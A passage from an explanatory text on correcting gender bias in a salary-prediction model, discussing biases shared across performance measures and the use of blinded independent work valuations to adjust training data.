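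The model also cannot detect a bias that all the measures share. Suppose the firm collects sales figures and customer ratings and converts both to equivalent pay, in thousands. Men lead women by 10 in the payroll, by 4 in sales and by 5 in ratings. The true gap could be 4, with sales unbiased and the payroll overstating the gap by 6. It could also be 0, with all three measures biased against women. The three observed gaps are not enough to determine four unknowns, the true gap and the bias in each measure, so the firm has to assume that at least one measure is fair, or know how biased it is.

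Independent valuations of a sample of employees' work would be a simpler source of evidence. Suppose assessors value the work of 100 men and 100 women, with random errors of about 5 per person. The firm then knows each group's average underpayment to within about 0.5. It can add these estimates to its historical salaries and train a group-blind model on the result. If the assessors are unbiased, that model will be close to 30 + 2 × years, and its squared error against the value of the work will typically be well under 1, compared with 18 for the original biased model. Unlike the constraints, this method also corrects the average level of pay. It uses gender to correct the training data but not to make an offer.

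The assessors may be biased too. If they undervalue every woman's work by 2, the corrected model's predictions for women will still be too low, though by much less than the payroll figures were. The firm can reduce this risk by hiding from the assessors who did the work, where possible.

With good valuations, the firm could determine whether the women's work is really worth 6 less than that of men with the same experience, but not whether the experience gap is unfair, since that depends on how the gap arose.
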